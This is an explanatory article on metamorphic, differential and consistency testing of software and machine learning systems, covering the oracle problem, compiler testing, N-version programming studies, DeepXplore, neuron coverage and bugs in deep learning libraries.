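# Metamorphic, differential and consistency testing of machine learning systems

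## How to test a program when nobody knows the right answer (1982–1998)

Metamorphic testing, differential testing and consistency checking are methods for finding errors in a computer program when testers don't know what its output should be. The tester collects several outputs and checks whether they could all be correct at once, rather than judging each one separately. Software engineers developed metamorphic and differential testing in the 1980s and 1990s for compilers, numerical routines and graph algorithms. Machine learning researchers adopted the methods later, because the correct output of a trained model is very often unknown too. For example, nobody has a list of correct outputs for every street scene a driving system will meet, and a forecast about next year can't be checked until then.

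### The oracle problem

Normally a tester picks an input, runs the program and compares the output with the correct one. This requires an *oracle*, which is any way of deciding whether an output is correct, such as a table of known values, an older trusted program or a human expert. William Howden introduced the term in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues. The correct answer is called the *ground truth*, whether or not anyone knows it. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of testing when no oracle exists, or when using one takes too much time or money.

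Testing theory mostly assumed that an oracle was available. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker objected in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* that many real programs have no practical oracle. Her clearest examples are programs that people write to find an answer they don't already know. Compilers pose a similar problem because it is hard to tell whether the machine code they produce does the same thing as the source code. So do programs that multiply the enormous numbers used in cryptography.

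Weyuker described two partial solutions. A tester who doesn't know the right answer can still recognise some wrong ones. If a program adds up the assets of a large company and prints $300, the tester can tell that the total is wrong without knowing the true one. Weyuker called this ability a *partial oracle*. It catches absurd outputs but misses plausible errors, such as a total that is off by 2%.

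The other option is a *pseudo-oracle*, an idea Weyuker had developed with Martin Davis. A separate team writes a second program for the same job, ideally in a different programming language, and the tester runs both on the same input. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. Writing the second program takes extra work, and the comparison misses errors when both teams make the same mistake.

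### Getting more out of a test that passed

The third idea came from *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998). They objected that testers generally discarded a test as uninformative once the program passed it. They proposed assuming that the program was still faulty, guessing what kind of fault the test might have missed, and using the test's input and output to build new inputs.

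Their first example is binary search, which finds a key in a sorted list. The program compares the key with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats on what remains. If no entries remain, it returns −1. The report's version contains one fault. When the key is larger than the middle entry, the search should continue from the next position, mid + 1, but the program continues from mid + 2, so it skips an entry each time it moves to the right half.

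The program searches for 25 in the array 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, with positions numbered from 1. The middle entry, at position 4, is 15. Since 25 is larger, the program should search positions 5 to 7, but it wrongly skips position 5 and searches only 6 and 7. The middle of those, rounding down, is position 6, which holds 25. The program returns 6, which is correct because the entry it skipped was not 25.

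The new step is to search for 25's neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7 if 25 is at position 6. For 18, the program again jumps to positions 6 and 7, finds 25 in the middle, turns left, and returns −1 because it has nothing left to search. For 40, it reaches position 6, turns right, jumps to position 8, past the end of the array, and again returns −1. Both answers are wrong, which reveals the fault.

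Working through the faulty code for every key shows how easy it would have been to miss:

| Key | Correct position | Faulty program returns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | −1 |
| 15 | 4 | 4 |
| 18 | 5 | −1 |
| 25 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 | 7 | −1 |

A tester who tried one key at random would miss the fault four times out of seven, but the neighbour rule exposes it from any of those four keys. The key 4 has no left neighbour, so the rule uses the entry just left of the middle of the array instead. That entry is 10, and trying it exposes the fault.

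The search for 25 is the *source input*, and the searches for 18 and 40 are *follow-up inputs*. A *metamorphic relation* is a rule that correct outputs must satisfy whenever their inputs are related in a stated way, and a *violation* is a set of outputs that breaks the rule. The choice of follow-up inputs depends on the suspected fault. The report also considers a program that overwrites position 6 with whatever key it received and then "finds" it there. To catch this fault, the tester searches for a number between the neighbours that is not in the array, such as 30, and expects −1.

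In binary search, the tester can still check the answer by looking at the array. The method becomes more interesting when no such check is available. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) uses the sine function as its standard example. Few people can say whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12). But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so a correct program must give the same value for 12 and π − 12, apart from rounding. Any larger difference means the program has an error, which the tester can detect without knowing the value of sin(12).

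The same approach works for shortest paths. The number of possible routes between two points grows exponentially with the size of the network, so checking them all is impractical in a large one. But if every link can be travelled in both directions, the shortest route from a to c is as long as the shortest route from c to a. In one of the 1998 examples, a faulty program returned a length of 34 from c to a, and running it again from a to c was enough to reveal the fault.

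Reversing the route can expose a fault even though the same faulty code runs both times, because the code takes different steps. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2004), in *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*, describe an experiment on 21 deliberately broken shortest-path programs, with 1,000 pairs of inputs for each. Swapping the endpoints exposed more failures than any other relation they tried. Renumbering the points of the network did worse, because the program then searched in much the same order as before and was more likely to return the same wrong answer twice. They advised choosing relations that make the second run as different from the first as possible.

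Some of this had precedents. Manuel Blum had already proposed "program checkers", small programs that check another program's outputs while that program is in use, and numerical programmers had long tested their routines against identities. The 1998 report gives an example in which checking a single output misses a fault. The program solves three linear equations correctly, so substituting the solution back into them reveals no error. When the tester swaps the second and third equations, which cannot change the solution, the program reports that no solution exists.

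### The general form

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give a compact statement of the logic. Write f(x) for the program's output on input x, and t(x) for the ground truth. The tester needs a condition P on inputs and a condition Q on answers such that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(t(x₁), …, t(xₙ)).

Whenever the inputs satisfy P, the true answers must satisfy Q. For the sine, P is "x₂ = π − x₁" and Q is "the two answers are equal". The tester picks inputs that satisfy P, runs the program, and checks whether the outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) satisfy Q. If they don't, at least one output is wrong.

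This argument doesn't show which output is wrong, but outside knowledge sometimes does. If a shortest-path program returns two valid routes of different lengths between the same two points, the longer one must be wrong, and the shorter one may be too. But if a program returns two different values for the same sine, the values alone don't show which is wrong.

A metamorphic relation need not be an equality. Segura's survey gives the example of a search engine, where adding a word to a query should never increase the number of results. Google returned about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", which satisfies the relation. The follow-up input can also depend on the source output. In binary search, for example, the tester has to know where the program found 25 before choosing what to look for next. A rule about a single output is not a metamorphic relation.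 Every sine lies between −1 and 1, so a program that returns 1.7 is wrong, but that rule is a partial oracle, as in the $300 example.

In *metamorphic testing*, a tester might have one route planner compute the distance from the station to the airport and back again, on roads open both ways, and compare the two distances. In *differential testing*, the tester would compare the distances that two planners from different companies compute from the station to the airport. Differential testing makes systematic use of Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, as William McKeeman did with compilers. *Metamorphic Testing*, a review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), does not count it as metamorphic because there is only one input.

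A *consistency check* is a metamorphic test whose relation comes from logic, probability or the rules of a domain. It is used when the ground truth is unavailable. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. The two must add up to 100%, so the tester knows that at least one is wrong without waiting to see whether it rains.

### What a violation measures

Violations do more than show that an error exists. They put a minimum on how much error there is.

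Suppose a tester has 1,000 photographs, makes a slightly darker copy of each, and runs all 2,000 images through a program that names the animal in the picture. Darkening a photograph slightly doesn't change which animal it shows, so the two labels in each pair should agree. A relation like this, where the output should stay the same, is called an invariance. If the labels differ in 120 pairs, at least one label in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 120 of the 2,000 labels (6%) are wrong.

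In general, if a fraction v of n pairs break the invariance, at least vn of the 2n outputs are wrong, so the error rate is at least v/2. This assumes that no two pairs share an output. If the tester had compared one photograph with 100 darker copies of itself, a single wrong label on the original could have broken all 100 pairs.

For numerical outputs there is a similar bound on the size of the error. Let a and b be two outputs that should both equal the same true value t, and let d be the gap between them. The distance from a to b can't be more than the distance from a to t plus the distance from t to b:

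d = |a − b| ≤ |a − t| + |b − t|.

If two outputs that should be equal differ by d, their errors add up to at least d, so at least one error is d/2 or more. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a program returns 0.8415 for the sine of 57.3 degrees and 0.8402 for the sine of 180 − 57.3 degrees. These differ by 0.0013, so at least one is off by 0.00065 or more. The true value is 0.8415 to four decimal places, so the second output is off by about 0.0013, twice the lower bound.

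The same reasoning works for entire probability distributions. *Tabular foundation models*, which are neural networks pre-trained to predict missing entries in tables, can predict two missing columns in either order, and both orders should give the same joint distribution. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) proves that if the two distributions differ, at least one of them is wrong by at least half the gap between them. Establishing this requires no labelled data.

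We usually can't tell how much of the real error a bound like this catches, because measuring the real error requires the ground truth. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, could measure it because they built 1,000 tiny worlds in which counting gives the exact probability of every event. They asked AI systems for the same probability in two different formats. In one case, a commercial system answered 0.84 in one format and 0.97 in the other. The answers differ by 0.13, so at least one had to be off by 0.065 or more. The exact probability was about 0.694, so both answers were too high, by about 0.15 and 0.28, and comparing them cannot detect the error they share. Across the four system configurations in the study, disagreement accounted for only 11% to 52% of the average error.

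Violating a relation puts a lower bound on a program's error, but satisfying it doesn't put an upper bound on that error. For example, a program that returns 0 for the sine of every angle satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, even though its output is wrong for almost every angle.

Real systems also give wrong answers consistently. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) compared the consistency of models' answers under small changes to the question with whether the answers were correct. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) were in the high-consistency group. In 78% of these consistent errors, all three altered versions of the question produced the same wrong answer. The odds of an error were about eight times higher among the inconsistent answers, but a tester who looked only at inconsistency would still have missed most of the errors.

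### Soundness and completeness

A test is *sound* if every violation it reports is a real error. It is *complete* if it finds every error. (Readers who go to the literature should watch out here. Barr and colleagues define both words in terms of the outputs a test accepts, which turns them around: in their usage a sound test never accepts a wrong output.)

Soundness depends on the relation holding for the inputs being tested. Where it doesn't hold, a violation is a *false alarm* that reveals no error in the program. Exceptions are easy to overlook, even in arithmetic. In *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), a relation for a simple addition function failed on 1% of the test data, always because both inputs were zero. A rule such as "doubling both numbers changes their sum" fails in the same case, even when the program is correct.

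False alarms also weaken the bounds. If 30 of the 120 mismatched pairs of photographs had come out too dark for anyone to recognise the animal, only 90 violations would count, and the guaranteed minimum error rate would fall from 6% to 4.5%.

Fluri and colleagues mostly use relations that hold without exception. They accept finding fewer errors in order to know that each one is real. Looser relations would turn up more candidates, but a person would have to sort through them. *GenMorph* (2023), which generates metamorphic relations automatically, is likewise designed first to avoid all false alarms and then to miss as few errors as possible.

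No practical set of metamorphic relations can guarantee that a program is correct. A correct program must satisfy every relation, but a wrong program can satisfy them too, as the sine program that always returns 0 does. Adding more relations helps, sometimes a lot. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) planted faults in small programs and had computing students think up relations to catch them. According to the 2018 review by Chen and colleagues, an average of three to six sufficiently different relations revealed at least 90% of the faults that a true oracle could detect. That's impressive, though these were textbook programs with precise specifications. The figure also counts a fault as revealed if it showed up at least once during testing, so it doesn't estimate how many of a program's outputs are right.

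The choice of relations and inputs matters a great deal. In another experiment from *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*, a faulty sine program gave correct outputs for all five angles whose sines the testers knew by heart: 0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2. Conventional testing with only these angles would have missed the fault. When the researchers used the same angles as source inputs for ten metamorphic relations, 25 of the 50 checks failed. One relation failed for every angle, while two never failed.

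One of the relations that never failed was sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1. Subtracting each of the five angles from π/2 gives the same set of five angles, so every follow-up input was one that the program was already known to handle correctly, and the check could not fail.

### Checks that cannot fail

Weyuker had warned in 1982 about a version of this problem that better inputs can't fix. Suppose a program computes both sines and cosines, and the tester checks that sin²x + cos²x = 1. If the programmer saved some work by computing the cosine as the square root of 1 − sin²x, the squares add up to 1 whatever the sine routine returns. For example, if it returns 0.3 for every angle, the cosine comes out as about 0.954, the squares are 0.09 and 0.91, and the program passes the check on every input.

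The weather forecaster can pass its check in the same way. If it calculates the chance of no rain by subtracting the chance of rain from 100%, the two always add up to 100%, even if the chance of rain was picked at random. A tester has to know how the program arrived at the second number before counting a pass as evidence.

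## Differential testing, from compilers to neural networks (1986–2020)

In differential testing, the tester runs several comparable programs on the same input and examines the cases where their outputs differ. Because the answers come from different programs, an identity built into one of them cannot make the comparison pass automatically. The comparison still fails to find an error if all the programs make it.

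### Comparing compilers

William McKeeman's group at the computer manufacturer DIGITAL tested C compilers this way in the 1990s. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) presents the method as a way to save human labour. A computer can write millions of test programs, but nobody can work out by hand what each one should print. If several compilers translate the same program and one of the results behaves differently, the tester has found a possible bug using only computer time. Crashes are even easier to identify as bugs, because a crash is never correct behaviour.

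The test programs have to be good, though. A compiler rejects a random string of characters in its first stage, so most of its code never runs. The group therefore wrote generators at seven levels of quality:

| Level | What the generator produces | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random characters | One compiler crashed on an overlong line |
| 2 | Valid C words and separators | One compiler crashed on the constant 1E1000 |
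| 3 | Grammatical C | One compiler rejected the legal expression 1==1==1 |
| 4 | Grammatical C with declared names and matching types | Some programs ran, giving the first interesting comparisons |
| 5 | C that obeys every rule a compiler can check before running it | Most programs ran, but many stopped on a division by zero |
| 6 | C that also obeys the rules that apply during the run | Differences now pointed to real bugs |
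| 7 | Level 6 programs built around a realistic template | Programs printed their variables at the end, so more differences showed |

The generators used a grammar with a probability attached to each rule. For example, an expression in C can be a single term, or another expression plus a term. The generator chooses between such options at random and keeps expanding until only C symbols remain. The probabilities have to favour the short options, or the expansion might never end.

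Level 6 deals with false alarms. The C standard doesn't define some results, such as shifting a 32-bit number by 40 places, so two correct compilers can produce different answers. When two outputs differed, the group generated the same test again, with each arithmetic operator replaced by a function that checked its operands first. If the check found a breach of the standard, they discarded the test. They didn't exclude all such programs in advance because that would also have excluded a lot of valid C. They also printed only a few significant digits of each decimal number, because they weren't interested in rounding differences.

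The surviving tests were typically 500 or 600 lines long, more than most developers would want to read. A program shortened them using 23 kinds of simple change, such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1. It kept a change if the problem remained, undid it if not, and stopped when a full round of changes made no further progress. This often took 10,000 compilations or more, but it reduced the test to a few lines.

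The method exposed new compiler bugs every day. Most were in the compilers that DIGITAL used for comparison, but a significant number were in its own. One compiler treated 1.1 as false, another took twenty minutes to compile a single shift operation, and an expression with 10,000 nested parentheses crashed a server.

The developers did not welcome the bug reports, because they had customer complaints to deal with and doubted that anyone would ever write such programs. The computer scientist Tony Hoare told the group, "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." McKeeman concluded that differential testing works best on software that already has few known errors.

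McKeeman also suggested using differential testing to rank compilers. A tester would run a million tests on competing compilers, treat the majority's answer as correct, and count how often each compiler fails. The developers of an outvoted compiler could then fix the bug or prove the majority wrong.

### How much error disagreement reveals

The bound from the darkened photographs also works for two programs, as long as every input has exactly one correct answer. If programs A and B differ on a fraction d of the inputs, their error rates must satisfy

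e_A + e_B ≥ d.

The exact relation shows what the bound leaves out:

e_A + e_B = d + u + 2s.

Here u is the fraction of inputs on which both programs are wrong but give different answers, and s is the fraction on which both give the same wrong answer. An input that only one program gets wrong adds one error and one disagreement. An input that both get wrong adds two errors, and adds a disagreement only if their answers differ.

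For example, two programs read 1,000 handwritten postcodes and differ on 80 of them. At least 80 of the 2,000 readings must be wrong. Now suppose someone checks every postcode by hand and finds this:

| Result | Postcodes | Wrong readings | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is wrong | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Only B is wrong | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both wrong, different readings | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Both wrong, same reading | 30 | 60 | 0 |
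| Both right | 890 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 80 |

The true number of errors is 150, almost twice the bound. A tester who examined all 80 disagreements would find 90 of them. The other 60 are on 30 postcodes where both programs give the same wrong answer, and the outputs don't distinguish these postcodes from the 890 that both programs read correctly. The problem is worse with yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers are always identical, so comparing the outputs misses every shared error.

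The size of s depends on how the programs' errors are related. In the example, A is wrong on 8.5% of the postcodes and B on 6.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about five or six postcodes (0.55%), but both are wrong on 40. Systems have *correlated errors* when they are wrong on the same inputs more often than they would be by chance.

### Programs that fail together

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to build very reliable software through *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write N versions of a program, the versions run in parallel, and the system chooses its output by vote. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two given versions fail together on only one input in a million.

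Knight and Leveson (1985) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, and a journal version followed in 1986. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification, each of which had to decide whether to launch a missile. Knight and Leveson later gave more details of the design in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The specification was six pages long and left the choice of algorithm to the programmer. Each program had to pass 200 test inputs, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. All 27 programs then ran on one million random inputs, drawn from a distribution that people at Boeing considered realistic.

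Individually, the programs did very well. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.0007, and the worst program failed on 0.9% of the inputs. But they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. On the worst inputs, eight of the 27 failed at once.

The statistical test compares the number of joint failures with the number that independence predicts. Let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on an input is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), which we can call P₀. The same rates give P₁, the chance that exactly one fails. The chance that two or more fail is then P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over N inputs, the number K of joint failures should be close to NP, and

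z = (K − NP) / √(NP(1 − P))

measures how far away it is, in standard deviations.

The 27 programs form 351 possible pairs. If they failed independently, a rough calculation from the published average failure rate of 0.0007 gives at most about 170 expected joint failures in a million inputs, give or take 13. A little over 200 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level, the level at which Knight and Leveson rejected it.

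Voting still helped. A vote among three of the programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program, an improvement of about 17 times. But if the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on at most 1.5 inputs in a million, so assuming independence made the system look more than 25 times as reliable as it was.

Many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in completely different parts of the programs. Two programmers can mishandle the same difficult case in different ways, and both programs then fail whenever that case comes up.

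The result upset advocates of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than the disciplined process the method required. In their own study, six teams had written flight-control software in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

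Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't measure joint failures, since different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested independence. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which Kelly took part, had also rejected independence.

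Knight and Leveson have the stronger statistical argument. Their critics reasonably objected to the use of students and small programs, but the same objection applied to the UCLA experiments, and nobody had shown that a stricter process reduces joint failures. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the one application they studied. Separation alone was not enough to prevent joint failures, since the two groups of students worked 3,000 miles apart and every correlated failure involved programs from both universities.

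Correlated errors harm differential testing less than they harm voting. A vote goes wrong when a majority of the programs fail, but a tester can spot a problem as long as one program gives a different answer. Running all 27 programs would have exposed even the inputs on which eight of them failed. A tester with only two programs has much less protection against correlated errors.

### Searching for disagreement between neural networks

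A neural network processes an input through layers of units called *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. Training adjusts the weights to fit examples, so no programmer writes the network's rules and there is no specification to check it against. But several networks often exist for the same task, so a tester can compare their outputs.

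*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) searched directly for inputs that made neural networks give different outputs, whereas McKeeman had generated random tests and waited for a difference. A direct search is possible because calculus shows how a small change to each pixel would affect a network's output.

The search starts with an unlabelled input that all the networks put in the same class c, such as a photograph that they all classify as a car. The program picks one network j at random and tries to make it change its answer while the others keep theirs. To do this, it looks for a modified input x that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

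Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁F_j(x)[c] + λ₂f_n(x).

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c. The first term raises the objective when the other networks still give "car" a high probability, and the second lowers it when network j does. The third term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron n that no test has activated yet, and including it steers the search towards unused parts of the networks. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms.

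Suppose three networks each assign a probability of 0.9 to the label "car" for a picture. With λ₁ = 1 and the neuron term left out, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a change to the picture lowers the probability to 0.3 for network j and 0.8 for the other two, the total rises to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3.

The program finds such changes by *gradient ascent*. It calculates how the total would respond to a small change in each pixel, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the total, and repeats. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights while keeping the input fixed. When network j gives a different answer from the others, the program saves the picture as a test and moves on to the next one.

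Without limits, this process could produce meaningless noise, so Pei and colleagues restricted the changes at every step. In one setting, the program could only make the whole picture lighter or darker. In others, it could alter one small rectangle, as if something were blocking the camera, or add several tiny black patches to imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, it could only add entries to the file that declares an app's components and permissions. It left the app's code unchanged, so a malicious app stayed malicious.

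They tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, starting from 2,000 inputs each time:

| Task | Differences found for each of the three networks |
|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| Classifying photographs | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Steering a car from video frames | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

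On average, the program found a test in less than a second on a laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same picture.

These numbers aren't error rates, because the program searched for disagreements. The 1,996 differences from 2,000 photographs mean that almost every photograph had a variant on which the networks disagreed, but they don't measure how often the networks disagree on ordinary photographs. Many of the differences may also have the same cause, and Pei and colleagues warn against judging image tests by their number alone. In steering, two different actions can both be safe, much as two C compilers can disagree and both be right.

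Comparing networks can also reveal differences in their training data. Pei and colleagues trained one digit-recognition network on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled as ones. They generated images that the first network read as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. The search can fail when two networks are nearly identical. It found no difference within 1,000 steps between networks whose training sets differed by one image out of 60,000.

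Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find a mistake that all the networks make. They didn't consider this a serious problem, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. This is the assumption that Knight and Leveson had rejected for ordinary programs, and there was less reason to trust it here. The three networks for each task learned from the same dataset, and some were close variants of one design. (A later section looks at shared errors in language models.)

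Pei and colleagues added 100 generated digit images, labelled by majority vote, to the training data and retrained the networks. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. This is some evidence that the majority was often right when the networks disagreed, but it doesn't show how often they were all wrong together.

### The trouble with neuron coverage

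The third term in the formula comes from an idea in ordinary software testing. Testers often measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's statements that their tests run, because a test can't find a fault in a statement that never runs. For neural networks this measure is almost useless. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs were enough to run 100% of the code for every network they tested. They proposed *neuron coverage* instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

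coverage = (number of neurons with output above t for some input) / (number of neurons).

With the threshold at 0.75, the same ten inputs never covered more than 34% of the neurons, which at least leaves room for further tests to raise coverage. Pei and colleagues also found that rewarding coverage produced more varied tests. In one run on handwritten digits, the average distance between a generated image and its original rose from 238 to 283, while the number of differences found fell from 871 to 776. That distance measures only how much the pixels changed, not whether the tests found more kinds of error.

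Many researchers adopted neuron coverage or proposed refinements of it, but others soon began to doubt it. Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019), in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, explain why the analogy with code coverage is weak. A fault in an ordinary program is in particular statements, so the tester has to run them to find it. A network's behaviour depends on computations spread across all its neurons, and a single neuron usually has little influence, so activating a new one doesn't necessarily bring the tester closer to an error.

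They recommended testing inputs for which the network's output is uncertain. Their uncertainty measures had a correlation of about 0.4 with mistakes on real images, and about 0.6 when they added adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to make the network misclassify them. The simplest measure, the probability that the network assigns to its top answer, was one of the best.

DeepXplore and similar tools search for errors and coverage at the same time, so the search for errors alone could explain their early successes. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this is the more likely explanation, since adversarial examples turn up throughout the space that the coverage measures divide into regions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that coverage is only weakly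 related to robustness.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the effect of coverage more directly. They took two standard methods for producing adversarial images and added a term that encouraged the network to activate more of its neurons. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks, with more than 200,000 images in total. Then they checked whether sets with higher coverage were better in three respects, with 64 results for each:

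| Quality of the tests | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Looking natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Producing a balanced range of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Most of the results would be in the middle column if coverage were a good guide to test quality. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't call it useless. In the same year, Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on tests from a coverage-guided tool for *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). They found that higher coverage didn't bring a matching improvement in the networks and that an ordinary adversarial method worked better, according to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

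Finding errors also doesn't improve a network by itself. Fixing a bug improves ordinary software, but a network has to be retrained, which may or may not help. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore chose tests by their *loss*, a measure of how badly the network gets them wrong, and retrained the network on them. Resistance to adversarial images improved by 50.65% more than with DeepGini, an earlier selection method. This is a fairly narrow measure of quality, but it shows whether the network improved, not just which neurons the tests switch on.

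Researchers keep proposing new versions of neuron coverage, and the argument over coverage continues. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews a recent version that works layer by layer and accounts for the distribution of activations.

### Testing the libraries underneath

Two differently trained networks can disagree because of their training or because of bugs in the software that runs them. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, list the training data, the program code, the execution environment and outside libraries as possible sources of a defect. To test the libraries, we can run one trained network on several of them and compare the outputs, which should be almost the same because the weights are identical.

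*CRADLE* (Pham, Lutellier and colleagues, 2019) applied differential testing to Keras, a library that let developers run the same network on any of three *back ends* (TensorFlow, CNTK or Theano), which did the calculations. In one example, a network correctly identified a photograph of a petri dish when run on TensorFlow, but on CNTK it called the dish an analogue clock and didn't include "petri dish" in its top five answers.

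The cause was a misplaced bracket. Many networks rescale the numbers in a layer by dividing them by their standard deviation, with a small constant ε added to avoid dividing by zero. The correct divisor is √(variance + ε), but the code for CNTK used √variance + ε. Usually this makes hardly any difference. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.001, the correct divisor is about 1.0005 and the faulty one is 1.001. But if the variance is 0.0001, they are about 0.033 and 0.011, and the faulty code makes the result about three times too large.

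An ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed this bug. It also affected a network for recognising dog breeds, which ranked the correct breed first for 29.9% of images on both back ends but made different mistakes on each. Comparing the answers image by image exposed the problem. The network in the petri dish example classified 580 of 5,000 images inconsistently.

The difficult part is deciding how large a difference has to be before it counts. Computers round decimal numbers, and back ends calculate in different ways, so their results almost never match exactly. Theano and CNTK always differed, by amounts from less than 0.0000000001 up to 0.00001. No single threshold suits every network. A drop in confidence from 95% to 80% probably won't change a simple digit reader's answer, while a drop from 60% to 45% might change a Go program's move.

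For classifiers, Pham and colleagues scored each back end by where it ranked the correct label. A back end gets 16 points for ranking it first, 8, 4, 2 and 1 for the next four places, and none below that. For the petri dish, TensorFlow scored 16 and CNTK scored 0, the largest possible gap. This method requires labelled images, but the labels only help to judge how serious a difference is. A wrong prediction alone wouldn't reveal a bug, since a correctly implemented network also makes mistakes.

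To locate a fault, CRADLE compares the intermediate results on the two back ends and looks for the point where the difference suddenly grows. This helps because a single run of the petri dish network made 781 calls to back-end functions. Across 30 networks and 11 datasets, CRADLE found 104 distinct inconsistencies and traced them to 12 bugs. Developers had fixed nine of these by publication, and three were previously unknown. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that a person still has to decide whether a discrepancy reveals a fault in the back end.

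The same review describes a later tool, Audee, which varies the structure, weights and inputs of networks and found 26 previously unknown bugs. CRADLE and a successor called LEMON needed existing networks and tested only how the libraries run them after training. *Muffin* (2022) generates new networks and tests training as well.

All these tools compare separate libraries, which takes a lot of work without a shared interface such as Keras. EAGLE (Wang, Lutellier and colleagues, 2022) needs only one library, on which it runs two networks that should be mathematically equivalent. By the definitions used here this is metamorphic testing, because the two networks are related inputs to a single system, although the paper calls it differential testing.

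Another option is to run one library on two kinds of chip. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) presents Centaur, a tool that looks for crashes and for results that differ between ordinary and graphics processors. It led to reports of 26 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the main deep learning libraries, and developers confirmed 18. In one case, TensorFlow gave different results on the two chips. PyTorch, which uses the same Nvidia software for graphics processors, gave consistent results, so the researchers concluded that the fault was in TensorFlow's own code. Developers rejected another report because they considered the difference normal rounding.

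Researchers have also used differential and metamorphic testing on deep learning compilers, which rewrite a network to run faster on particular hardware. The rewritten network should still give nearly the same outputs as the original. *ProCerDCL* (2026) aims to verify these compilers' optimisations probabilistically, without access to their internals.

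## Metamorphic testing of classifiers and driving systems (2008–2019)

Even when the underlying library works correctly, a machine learning system can give a wrong answer because the learning code has a bug, or because correct code learned the wrong thing from its data. For example, a spam filter might block a harmless email in French because the code divides by the wrong total when it calculates how often suspicious words appear. A filter with correct code might block the same email because every French email in its training data was spam.

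Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, use "bug" for any gap between what a system does and what it should do, so the blocked email is a bug either way. But the developers need to know which kind of bug they have, because debugging correct code won't help. Ben Braiek and Khomh add that both the data and the model can be badly designed or badly implemented, which makes the cause even harder to find.

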